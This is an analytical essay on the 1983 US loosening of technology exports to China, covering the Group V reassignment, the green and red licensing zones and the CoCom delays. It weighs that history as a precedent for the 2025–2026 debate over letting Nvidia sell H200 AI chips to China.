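# The 1983 loosening of US technology exports to China as a precedent for AI chip policy

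## What the United States changed in 1983 and why

In November 1983 the Reagan administration moved China into Country Group V, the US export-control category for most friendly countries, and made it much easier for American firms to sell Chinese buyers computers, electronics and chipmaking equipment. These goods were dual-use, meaning they had both civilian and military uses. In today's debate over whether the United States should let China buy AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, some people cite the 1983 decision as a warning and others as a policy that served American interests.

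### How an export licence worked

The Export Administration Act of 1979, the law behind the controls, aimed to restrict goods that could harm American security by adding significantly to another country's military strength. It left nearly all the detail to regulations. *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China* (Nimmo, 1984) describes how the system worked. The Commerce Department kept a Commodity Control List of more than 200 entries, covering machine tools, chemicals, electronics and many other goods, and sorted every country except Canada into lettered groups. The product's entry on the list and the destination's group together determined which licence an exporter needed. Many sales needed only a general licence, a standing permission that required no application. The others needed a validated licence, in which Commerce authorised a specific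 shipment to a specific buyer for a stated use.

Commerce decided most applications on its own, but the Defense Department had a statutory right to review exports to countries under US national-security controls, including most communist countries. The two departments often clashed. In *The 1983 Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations*, Lee (1985) describes how a disputed case went first to a committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, then to their deputy assistant secretaries, and finally to a Cabinet-level review board. The 1979 Act allowed 90 days for a case that Commerce handled alone and 150 for one that it referred to other agencies.

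Some sales to China needed approval from US allies as well as from Washington. The United States and its allies had set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. It met in Paris, and its members were Japan and the NATO countries other than Iceland. If an American firm wanted to sell China something on CoCom's list above a certain technical level, the US government had to submit the case to the other members. CoCom had no treaty and worked by consensus. The Heritage Foundation's *Export Controls and the Hard Case of China* notes that any member could therefore veto another's sale. A review could take 90 days.

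### From embargo to Group V

For two decades, export controls were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union. Washington embargoed all trade with China in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, and the allies ran a separate committee with a stricter list of restricted goods for China than for Moscow. The allies gave up this gap, the original "China differential", in 1957. The United States kept its embargo until 1971, while Chinese buyers bought many of the embargoed goods from Europe and Japan.

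According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (1997), a chronology of US sanctions, Commerce put China in Group Z, the most restricted, when it drew up its country groups in 1965. President Nixon ended the embargo in June 1971, and on 15 February 1972, just before his trip to Beijing, the government moved China to Group Y, which included the Soviet Union and most of its allies. For the rest of the decade, the declared US aim was to treat China and the Soviet Union alike.

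The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 brought back the China differential, the gap between US export controls on China and on the Soviet Union, this time in China's favour. President Carter stopped high-technology sales to the Soviet Union, and his defense secretary, Harold Brown, told the Chinese that the United States would consider selling them dual-use equipment case by case. On 25 April 1980 the United States gave China its own export-control category, Group P. Lee found that the new category hardly changed the licensing procedure, although the guidelines behind it did loosen.

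The Reagan administration first tried to widen China's access to American technology with a formula. Under the "two-times" rule of 1981, China could buy equipment twice as advanced as the level the United States had approved for the Soviet Union before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Nobody clearly defined "twice as advanced", and even sales below the threshold went through a security review by several agencies. The administration also sent inconsistent signals. In June 1982, an American ambassador described China as a friendly country while the administration was tightening licensing, after intelligence reports that technology was leaking to China and the Soviet Union. Three months later, the administration let China buy a computer of a type that Americans used to simulate missile flights.

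According to the State Department memorandum *Technology Transfer for China* (28 April 1983), more than 97 percent of trade with China in 1982, by value, was approved. The refusals involved a few conspicuous items in four military "mission areas": nuclear weapons, intelligence gathering, anti-submarine warfare and electronic warfare. In those areas, the two-times rule often limited China to much the same goods as the Soviet bloc. Chinese leaders resented this enough that the officials ranked technology second only to Taiwan among the irritants in the relationship.

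No agency wanted to tighten controls, and none wanted to treat China like an ordinary non-communist country. The memorandum set out three packages between those poles:

- keep the permitted level of technology where it was and run the system better;
- move China to Group V, with a "green line" below which China would get the same treatment as other friendly, non-allied countries and a "red line" above which the agencies would presume denial;
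- set a benchmark for militarily sensitive goods at 75 percent of the best technology readily available to the rest of the world.

The rules that Commerce issued in November closely resemble the second option. Officials valued the move to Group V partly as a symbol, because it put China among countries such as India, and they meant to keep the security controls so that Washington could "tighten the screws later if needed". The same papers included a bolder option, replacing national-security controls on China with foreign-policy controls. That would have removed the Defense Department's statutory veto, and officials expected it to be the hardest option to sell to Congress. The administration did not adopt it.

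Group V was a category in American regulations with no CoCom equivalent, so moving China into it did not take China out of CoCom's controls. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Transfer to China* (1987), a study for Congress, pointed out that China was the only country in the group whose imports still faced CoCom review and US national-security controls. The group was a catch-all that included Syria and Iran as well as Britain and France, so the common remark that China joined the same category as the NATO allies is accurate but not very informative. China also did not get all the privileges of membership. For example, Lee notes that a firm could send most strategic goods to other Group V countries in single shipments worth up to $1,000 without applying for permission, while the limit on the same goods for China was zero.

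### The three zones

The technical guidelines that came with the new letter mattered more than the letter itself. They covered the seven kinds of product that the administration thought most important to China's modernisation: computers, computerised instruments, microcircuits, electronic instruments, recording equipment, oscilloscopes and semiconductor manufacturing equipment. The administration sorted applications for these products into three zones.

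| Zone | What it held | Who reviewed it | Starting presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Goods with minimal security risk | Commerce alone | Routine approval |
| Intermediate | Very high technology | Defense and other agencies, case by case | Approval, unless the sale posed a clear threat to US security |
| Red | The most advanced technology, with direct uses in advanced weapons | Defense and other agencies | Denial |

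Commerce officials expected 75 percent of applications to export to China to fall in the green zone. This forecast counted applications and did not measure how much American technology was open to China. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Export Policy and National Security* gives a better idea of how high the green line was. It estimated that export controls covered about $80 billion of US foreign sales in 1985, and that about 70 percent of this, $56 billion, involved technology below the old green line for China. The red list was secret, but one official description of it was technology that the United States would not usually share even with its closest allies.

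The largest change of principle was in the intermediate zone. Until then, as Nimmo explained, a sale could go ahead only if a precedent or guideline clearly allowed it, so the exporter carried the burden of proof. Now an agency that objected had to show that the sale was a clear threat. For an exporter with a borderline product, this could matter more than any technical limit, because doubtful cases were now to be decided in the exporter's favour.

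The regulation also named the military uses that could bring extended review or denial. By this time there were six: nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, electronic warfare, anti-submarine warfare, intelligence gathering, power projection and air superiority. The restriction applied to exports that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to one of them. Outside that list, Commerce could approve a licence even when the buyer or the use was military, and even when the goods might contribute to Chinese military development. The drafters accepted some military benefit to China but tried to keep it out of those six fields. Lee goes too far in saying that the only question left was whether goods might leak from China to a hostile third country, such as North Korea, because Commerce could still deny exports that would contribute to the six uses.

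Before 1983, a medium-sized mainframe computer that processed data at 100 megabits a second would have needed a lengthy review by several agencies, because the threshold for that review was as low as 32 megabits a second. Officials would have checked it against 14 technical parameters, and the exporter could not have predicted the decision. The 1983 rules cut the parameters to five and put most such computers in the green zone up to 155 megabits a second. If the machine passed on the other four parameters, Commerce could license it alone, with a target of ten days. Other agencies would have examined a 200-megabit machine, normally with approval presumed. Either export would still have needed review by CoCom in Paris if the machine was on CoCom's list.

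Under the old policy, the United States had usually refused exports of most 16-bit microcomputers then on the market. Almost all of these smaller machines also became routine exports, as did equipment for making large-scale integrated circuits, the chips of the day that held thousands of components.

### The reasons the administration gave

The administration said publicly that it wanted a "strong, secure and friendly China". It argued that American technology would help China modernise and draw it into the world economy, which would strengthen political ties. The main motive was to counter the Soviet Union. The United States had begun to favour China in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Office of Technology Assessment later wrote that technology transfer built ties with a useful counterweight to Moscow and strengthened China against it. Some supporters also argued that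 a growing military gap between China and the Soviet Union endangered the region.

The argument for loosening controls depended on officials' judgment that China was so far behind, economically and militarily, that it was unlikely to threaten the United States unless it received the most advanced military systems in bulk. Critics, most prominently Senator Jake Garn, answered that Washington had made the same kind of bet on the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

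The commercial case for looser controls rested on foreign availability, meaning the buyer's ability to get a comparable product from another country. American firms complained that they were losing Chinese orders to European and Japanese competitors whose governments answered export applications faster, and that China would get the goods anyway. Small firms suffered most, since few could hold a contract open for months. Officials put high-technology trade with China at $350 million in 1982 and about $1 billion in 1983, and expected the new rules to raise it to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion in 1984. They said the technology on offer was comparable to what other large developing countries could already buy.

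### What happened in practice

On 10 November 1983, less than two weeks before China's reassignment took effect, the Under Secretary for International Trade warned Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige that the policy was "in danger of foundering". His memorandum, the Department of Commerce's *Technology Transfer Policy Towards the People's Republic of China* (1983), explained that almost every licence, including those in the green zone, still needed CoCom's approval, which could take 60 to 90 days or longer. A sale that Washington cleared in ten days might then wait three months for CoCom in Paris. Premier Zhao Ziyang had told Baldrige in May that China did not want to be "a small 'P'" inside "a big 'V'", and the Under Secretary feared that this would happen.

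An American who spoke to a French official in Paris had expected to find that the allies were protecting their own sales or were afraid of offending Moscow. The official gave him other reasons. He wondered what China would be like in five, ten or fifteen years, and said that the Americans had never properly explained what they expected of it. He added that Chinese ministries were asking for items of clear military relevance under civilian labels. He also found it hard to reconcile an outpouring of technology to China with a huge list of goods forbidden to the Soviet Union, and suggested that perhaps much of what Washington now wanted to sell to Beijing could go to Moscow without any risk. This was one man's private view, and the American who passed it on was arguing for more diplomacy, so it is weak evidence of what CoCom's members thought as a group. But it shows that senior US officials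 had been told of doubts about China's long-term direction before the rules came out.

The number of cases was itself a problem. According to Nimmo, CoCom considered 825 US cases on China in 1983, and officials expected to send it 3,500 in 1984. The Under Secretary's figures were slightly higher, 890 and perhaps 4,000. The administration promised CoCom more money, staff and couriers.

In the first quarter of 1984, Commerce approved 1,163 applications for technology exports to China, worth $315 million, up from 555 worth $61 million a year earlier. Yet total US exports to China rose by only about 10 percent in the first half of the year. Lee blamed CoCom, which by then had more China applications pending than all other applications combined. France wanted easier treatment for its own sales to the Soviet Union in return for its help on China, and American firms suspected that rival governments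 were deliberately delaying their contracts. The Office of Technology Assessment later found many such suspicions on all sides but little hard evidence that governments were breaking the rules.

In December 1985, the CoCom countries agreed to let their governments license a range of exports to China without sending each case to CoCom in Paris. The Under Secretary had asked for a similar change two years earlier. At the same time, the United States widened the green zone to cover certain items in 27 categories of the control list. The number of American cases on China sent to CoCom fell from 287 in January 1986 to 187 in April 1987.

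The Office of Technology Assessment published the value of the licences that Commerce approved for China in these years:

| Year | All approved licences | Computing equipment | Semiconductor manufacturing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $2.00 billion | $1.16 billion | $23 million |
| 1985 | $5.49 billion | $3.90 billion | $95 million |
| 1986 | $3.37 billion | $2.69 billion | $74 million |

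The total had been only $374 million in 1980, and computers accounted for most of the large increase. Chipmaking equipment made up more than 60 percent of the 1980 total, or at least $224 million, which is more than twice the 1985 figure for such equipment. Approvals for this equipment were therefore higher in 1980, when China entered Group P, than in any of the three years after it entered Group V. China was short of foreign currency by 1986, which probably explains part of that year's fall.

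None of these figures measures what China received. The 1985 licences were worth more than all US exports to China that year, which came to $3.86 billion, including farm products. Several American firms might apply to make the same sale, and many sales fell through. Exporters who returned used licences to the Commerce Department in 1986 had shipped $483 million of the $761 million in goods they were licensed to ship. Lee's figure of $2.8 billion in high-technology exports for the first eleven months of 1984 needs the same caution, because it is well above the value of all the licences approved that year and more than half of the total trade between the two countries in the first ten months.

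Long delays continued after the reforms. In December 1986, applications that Commerce referred to other agencies still took more than 200 days on average, compared with 77 days for all China cases. Outright refusals were rare, at about 1 percent of the cases closed that month. Commerce could also return an application without a decision, which some critics saw as a quiet way of refusing it. It did so with 29 percent of the cases it closed in January 1985, but only 9 percent in December 1986. Officials disagreed about whether the red zone still existed. Commerce officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that in effect it did, while Defense officials said they judged everything above the green line case by case.

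Washington was also able to halt the easing. In October 1987 the administration suspended further liberalisation because China had sold Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. It resumed liberalisation in March 1988, saying it was satisfied that the sales had stopped, and the easing lasted until the Tiananmen killings of June 1989.

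## The case that the opening was a mistake and a warning for AI chips

The case against the opening rests on what happened once the Soviet Union, the reason for it, was gone. In its strongest form, it has four premises:

1. In 1983 the United States gave China better technology to strengthen it against a common enemy, the Soviet Union.
2. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the United States no longer needed China as a counterweight.
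3. The equipment stayed in China, along with the skills that Chinese engineers had gained from it, and the United States could not take either back.
4. China went on to become the main rival of the United States.

On this view, Washington gave its future rival a lasting gain in return for about eight years of help against Moscow. The lesson drawn is that a government should not sell a potential rival any technology that adds to the rival's power unless it would still accept the sale after the reason for it had gone. By the same reasoning, the United States should not allow AI chip sales to China for the sake of revenue or better relations, because China would keep what it had built with the chips after those benefits faded.

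Few people would dispute the second and fourth premises. The third depends on how much China gained from American equipment in particular, which the licence figures from the 1980s cannot settle because they do not show what China received. But the argument requires only that American exports helped China in ways the United States would now want to undo, not that they caused China's rise.

### The warnings of 1983

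In June 1983, soon after the administration announced its plans, Senator Jake Garn of Utah compared them with American policy during détente, the easing of relations with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Garn, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, said the Soviets had taken the technology they wanted for their military and then refused to change their foreign policy in return. In September he asked how Congress could know that Americans would not also "come to experience the use of our own technology against us" with China.

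Nimmo, who recorded both statements, called this the opponents' greatest fear. Garn was claiming that under détente the goods had helped the Soviet military and the goodwill had achieved nothing. As an example, he said that the missile the Soviets had just used to destroy a Korean airliner was probably a copy of the American Sidewinder. The example was weaker than his argument, because the Sidewinder was a weapon and the dispute over China concerned dual-use goods such as computers.

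Critics also warned that China, whose interests differed from those of the United States, might use American technology in a conflict over Korea, Indochina or the Taiwan Strait. Sales could also alarm China's smaller neighbours, and even Japan, by suggesting a closer military partnership than Washington or Beijing intended. Some critics questioned the policy even as a way to contain Moscow. They feared that the Soviet Union would respond to the sales by building up its forces, leaving China less secure.

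Nimmo expected the new rules to increase trade, but she reminded exporters that friendly relations could quickly turn hostile, as they had with the Soviet Union. The French official who wondered what China would be like in fifteen years had a similar worry. These warnings depended only on the possibility that Chinese and American interests would diverge while China still had the technology, not on foreseeing the Soviet collapse.

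### The verdict in hindsight

In *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, the analyst Richard Gray wrote that in hindsight it was easy to see the decisions to favour China as "tactically sound but strategically flawed". He argued that every administration from Nixon to Clinton had a clear reason to reward China for siding with the United States. But the administrations held very different views of the relationship, and policy swung from a total embargo to selling weapons to the Chinese military by the 1980s.

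Gray's history most undermines the assumption behind the 1983 rules that Washington could tighten the controls later if it needed to. After the Tiananmen killings of June 1989, the George H. W. Bush administration did tighten some controls. It stopped arms transfers and suspended military exchanges and licences for some dual-use items, such as satellites. CoCom postponed its planned easing of controls on exports to China.

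Then the Cold War ended, and export controls generally loosened. Bush proposed removing 30 industrial items from the CoCom lists and cutting the core list of dual-use goods. CoCom shortened its lists further from 1991, and in 1994 its members agreed to close it. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, governments report sensitive sales twice a year but decide for themselves what to license, and China is not a target. The Soviet collapse thus removed the reason for helping China and also much of the system for restricting exports to it.

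This history does not show that the 1983 decision itself was a mistake. Gray is judging more than twenty years of policy, and the allies would probably have relaxed their controls after the Cold War whatever Washington had decided in 1983. His advice for today is also more cautious than a call for tougher controls. He recommends modest objectives and a durable strategic aim, and doubts that the United States can still persuade its allies to restrict trade with China as it did in the 1950s.

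One objection to calling the opening a mistake is that the judgment relies on hindsight, since a decision can be right on the evidence available and still turn out badly. In 1983 the Soviet Union was fighting in Afghanistan, China was poor and technologically backward, and hardly anyone expected the Soviet state to disappear within a decade. Gray concedes much of this by calling the policy tactically sound.

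The objection defends the officials well. The warnings show that they could have foreseen the risk, but a government can foresee a risk and still be right to take it. Garn's warning doesn't prove that his judgment was better than theirs, because people who oppose trade with every communist country will sometimes be right about one of them. The objection is weaker against the lesson for later policy. Even if the decision was reasonable, the officials gave too little weight to how long China would keep the technology after its alignment with Washington ended.

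### US controls on AI chips since 2022

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later tightened the rules. In the Council on Foreign Relations collection *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire describes the rules' aim as keeping the largest possible lead over China in AI.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were still not for sale there. The US government was to receive 25 percent of the revenue. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which draws on Reuters, the arrangement put a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they entered the United States on their way from TSMC's factories in Taiwan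 to China.

In January 2026 the administration eased its licensing policy so that officials would review H200 applications case by case, subject to security conditions. The 1983 rules had also required case-by-case review for very high technology. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. If all ten had that allowance, they could buy up to about a million chips in total.

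Deliveries were slow. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first limited deliveries in August. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

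Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would come to only $4,000 for each of those chips, which is implausibly low, so either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales to China. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but she did not explain why.

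In the early 1980s Chinese leaders resented Washington for refusing them technology. But in 2026 Beijing held back chips that Washington had licensed, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American suppliers.

By then Washington was tightening other controls. On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), released a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the restrictions by renting American chips in foreign data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or owned by Chinese parent companies. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,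 where officials see a risk of diversion to China. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The two governments remained at odds over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Congress was moving in the same direction. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) links this to allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Huang resigned in November but returned to the job by the end of the month. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang*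 (2026), he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and had never given the businesswoman confidential information.

On the day of the hearing Tim Scott, who now holds Garn's old post as the committee's chairman, supported adding new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three measures:

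- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department make companies keep track of advanced AI chips after export, by checking either locations or inventories.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

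None of the three bills was law on 4 December 2026. If Congress passes them, officials could still license H200 sales case by case, but Congress would have a chance to block each licence. The MATCH Act also shows that when CoCom closed, the United States lost the veto it had in 1983 over allies' sales of controlled equipment to China. Washington now has to press allied governments to adopt similar controls.

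### The argument against selling the H200

Opponents of the H200 decision argue that the sales relieve China's most serious shortage. In the CFR collection, McGuire says that chips are the only ingredient of AI in which China trails the United States, because it cannot make enough of them and the ones it makes are worse. He says China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He notes that China's premier, Li Qiang, and the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng, have named the lack of American chips as the main constraint.

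The H200 is an older chip, but McGuire argues that its age offers little protection because developers can train the most advanced models by connecting large numbers of weaker chips. If he is right, limiting the total number of chips matters at least as much as limiting the performance of each one. At the time of the decision, he said the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then on sale in China. He worried most that Nvidia might sell China three million H200s in a year, far more than the roughly one million that the reported allowances would permit. He also expected China, with more chips, to build data centres abroad that would compete with American ones.

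Michael Horowitz, in the same collection, worries more about military power. He argues that competition for AI markets will take many years, but military competition could peak much sooner. Many American military leaders believe that Xi wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, and Horowitz cites research showing that the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia chips. The 1983 critics also named the Taiwan Strait as a place where China might use American technology.

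Zongyuan Zoe Liu, the third contributor, objects to the reversal itself. She argues that Washington's controls gave China a reason to become self-sufficient, and that relaxing them gave it chips to use in the meantime. In her view, China also learned that the United States backs down under pressure, so future controls will give Washington less leverage. Gray's history describes similar swings between restriction and accommodation, though he attributes them to changes in administrations, the international situation and Chinese politics.

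A newer argument concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, attributes it to the AI company Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls. They think the first country to automate AI research fully could gain a decisive lead, and that the United States has limited time to use its advantage in chips. Some also want American companies to slow down for safety, which they think the country can risk only if China slows down too. If AI progresses more gradually, as Huang and others expect, delaying China by a year or two matters much less.

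The weakest point in the case against the sales is that China has not bought many of the chips. Horowitz had warned that China might refuse them, as it had refused Nvidia's earlier H20 chip. As long as Beijing restricts imports, American permission does little to relieve the shortage. Opponents can reply that Chinese demand for computing power is growing, that several companies bought chips anyway, and that Beijing can lift its restrictions at any time. If it did, and the stock in Hong Kong is as large as Reuters reported, China could receive many chips quickly.

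Gray does not discuss sales of AI chips to China, and none of the three CFR contributors mentions the 1980s, so the analogy combines their separate accounts. It is imperfect because in 1983 the United States was helping a country it saw as a partner against a greater danger. By the time Trump approved H200 sales to China, many American officials and legislators regarded China itself as the greater danger. There was no common enemy to justify the risk, and the expected gains were revenue and, as Huang and others argue, Chinese dependence on American technology.

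For opponents of the sales, this difference strengthens the warning, because today's officials, unlike those of 1983, cannot say they did not know China would become a rival. But it also makes the precedent less necessary to their case. Someone who thinks the Soviet threat justified the 1983 opening can consistently oppose the H200 sales.

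## The case that the opening was sound or teaches another lesson

Some people reject the warning drawn from 1983 because they think the bargain with China was good. Others think an American refusal would have changed little, since Europe and Japan were selling China similar goods. Still others think the main lesson of the Cold War as a whole is that denying technology to a rival has serious drawbacks. The first two views are hard to reconcile, because if China could have bought the same goods elsewhere, American permission was a smaller favour to Beijing than the bargain's defenders suppose.

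### A bargain that suited its time

Defenders of the 1983 loosening share the Reagan administration's view that China was too weak to be a great danger and was useful as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Lee, writing in 1985, called the new rules "prudent and appropriate" and said the friendship between the two countries rested partly on the idea that an enemy's enemy is a friend. Beijing and many American firms wanted the controls loosened further, but Lee opposed this because Chinese politics were volatile and the country might return to Maoist isolation.

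In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that looser export controls on China carried only a moderate direct risk. China's tanks, aircraft and submarines were out of date, and its army had performed poorly against Vietnam in 1979. The office expected that China would need several decades to become a serious threat to the United States, but could put pressure on American allies in East Asia sooner. It also expected the risk to grow as Chinese industry improved. That forecast has held up well. It placed the main danger of the policy decades away, while the Soviet threat was immediate.

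The evidence that Moscow felt the pressure comes mainly from *The Fudan Fulcrum*, an essay by Jacqueline Deal published by the Reagan Foundation. It discusses Reagan's speech at Fudan University in Shanghai on 30 April 1984, in which he offered Chinese students and scientists access to American research. Deal argues that Reagan meant Moscow to hear the offer too. To show how Soviet leaders read such moves, the essay cites a book co-written by their foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. The book listed the radars, satellite tracking stations and transport aircraft that Washington had approved for China in 1980, and the nearly 2,000 Chinese specialists who trained in the United States that year. It also reported that CoCom's members had secretly agreed to let China buy non-nuclear offensive weapons.

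Soviet leaders evidently took American help for China seriously and probably overrated it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that China had signed few contracts for Western arms, apparently because it could not afford them. But the English edition of the Soviet book came out in 1983, so it records reactions to Carter's policy and Reagan's first years, not to Group V.

Deal also credits Reagan's wider strategy, which included missile defence and new nuclear missiles in Europe, with winning the Cold War. Less than a year after the speech, Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow, wanting to leave Afghanistan and restore cooperation with China. The Soviet Union was under so many pressures at once that nobody can say how much China's access to American technology contributed to that change.

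Supporters of the policy also argued that a stronger China would tie down Soviet forces that might otherwise fight American allies. The Heritage Foundation's *The "China Card"* set out this argument and estimated that about a quarter of the Soviet army, navy and air force was already near China. This helped NATO, but Moscow had begun its build-up on the Chinese border in the 1960s, long before China could buy American computers. The quarrel between the two countries had already tied down those forces, so American technology could at most add to the effect.

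Beijing was also a cautious partner. The Heritage Foundation's *The Limits to U.S.-China Strategic Cooperation* quotes Premier Zhao Ziyang as saying in September 1982 that China would not play "the American card against the Soviet Union". China opened talks with Moscow that autumn, and when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger hinted at closer strategic cooperation on a visit in 1983, Chinese leaders responded coolly. They resented the limits on technology, so the new rules may have kept them from drifting further from Washington, but the two countries never became formal allies. Intelligence was a more concrete gain. The Office of Technology Assessment mentioned reports that the two governments were cooperating on sensitive intelligence gathering.

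A Wilson Center publication calls the United States and China "tacit allies" in the last two decades of the Cold War and concludes that both benefited. Deal agrees that the United States gained but concedes much about the long run. Chinese military writers saw access to Western technology as a chance to overtake richer countries. In July 1984, a senior Chinese officer recommended in the army's newspaper that military reformers "use the enemy as a teacher". In March 1986, Deng Xiaoping launched the 863 Program, a state plan for high technology. By 2001, more than three-quarters of the experts on its committees had studied abroad.

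Deal thinks that Reagan understood the Chinese government well, and that no recent president before Donald Trump confronted its methods. In this defence, much of the critics' history is right, but the mistake came later, after the Soviet collapse, when China kept its access to American technology even though the two countries no longer had a common enemy.

### What a refusal would have achieved

The American embargo of the 1960s, which sent Chinese buyers to Europe and Japan, suggests that refusing to loosen exports in 1983 would have achieved little. Lee explains that the embargo had worked better at first because the United States came out of the Second World War far ahead of other suppliers. Once Europe and Japan recovered, the embargo cost American firms sales without keeping the goods from China.

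Congress came to a similar view in the Export Administration Act of 1969. It found that unwarranted restrictions harmed the US balance of payments, particularly when they were stricter than those of America's allies. The Act also dropped the ban on exports that would only add to another country's economic strength.

American exporters' complaints about slow licensing before the 1983 reform fit this pattern. The American construction machinery maker Caterpillar had a similar experience in the Soviet market. While its licences were pending, its Japanese competitor Komatsu took most of the market share Caterpillar lost, according to Multinational Monitor (1987).

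Even after the 1983 reform, the United States was slower than other governments to decide on exports to China. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment found that other governments could generally decide on even sophisticated dual-use exports in a few weeks. Only the United States also controlled goods not on CoCom's list. Japan was exporting twice as much to China as the United States was. West Germany exported a complete semiconductor plant to China in 1985, and Japan's NEC joined a Chinese partner to make 16-bit microcomputers, which Washington had usually refused to sell before 1983. The office concluded that tightening American controls again would "alienate China without denying it access to advanced technology".

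These sales do not prove that a refusal in 1983 would have failed. Most came after Washington had begun to relax its own rules, and Washington could have vetoed sales of goods on CoCom's list if it was willing to quarrel with its allies. That power had limits, as the allies had shown in 1957 when they rejected the stricter China list. Japan's lead in the Chinese market was also partly due to foreign aid, official finance and the high dollar. The Office of Technology Assessment found it difficult to say how many sales American firms had lost because of export controls.

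Availability also varied greatly by technology. The office published a list of 38 technologies critical to anti-submarine warfare. Fifteen, such as the design of sonar transducers and low-noise machinery, were not sold commercially, and governments could control them easily. Ten, including minicomputer design, were so widely available that the office considered controls futile. Less sophisticated versions of the other thirteen, which included microelectronics and spectrum analysers, were on the market. For technologies like these, an American refusal could have delayed China and left it with inferior versions without denying it the capability entirely.

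### The costs of denial

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) draws three lessons from CoCom's controls on the Soviet Union: lists of restricted goods grow, the goods get through anyway, and enforcing the lists strains alliances.

Export control lists grow partly because most advanced civilian technology has some military use. Presidents also use controls to punish or reward behaviour on other matters, and politicians don't want to be blamed for a sale that later helps an enemy. Some Soviet units invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a Soviet factory with Western equipment, and exports that had seemed harmless became a scandal. Washington then pressed its allies to tighten controls even on ordinary personal computers. Lind and Mastanduno see similar growth in the chip controls. In October 2023 the United States extended licensing requirements to 43 more countries, and in December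 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to the controls.

By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had acquired some 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had. The Defense Department calculated that these efforts cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

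Competition between allies further weakened export controls. Toshiba Machine of Japan at first refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. A Leningrad shipyard used the Japanese machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

Lind and Mastanduno allow that the controls may have had some effect. They cite Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology and thought the embargo "probably" did constrain the Soviet military. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy was the larger obstacle, because it could not make good use of the technology it obtained.

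The worst quarrel among the allies followed Poland's declaration of martial law in 1981. The United States, which already opposed a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to western Europe, imposed sanctions and applied them to European companies as well as American ones. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their Soviet contracts.

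Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to cause more trouble than those on the Soviet bloc did. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about a tenth of the CoCom countries' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals.

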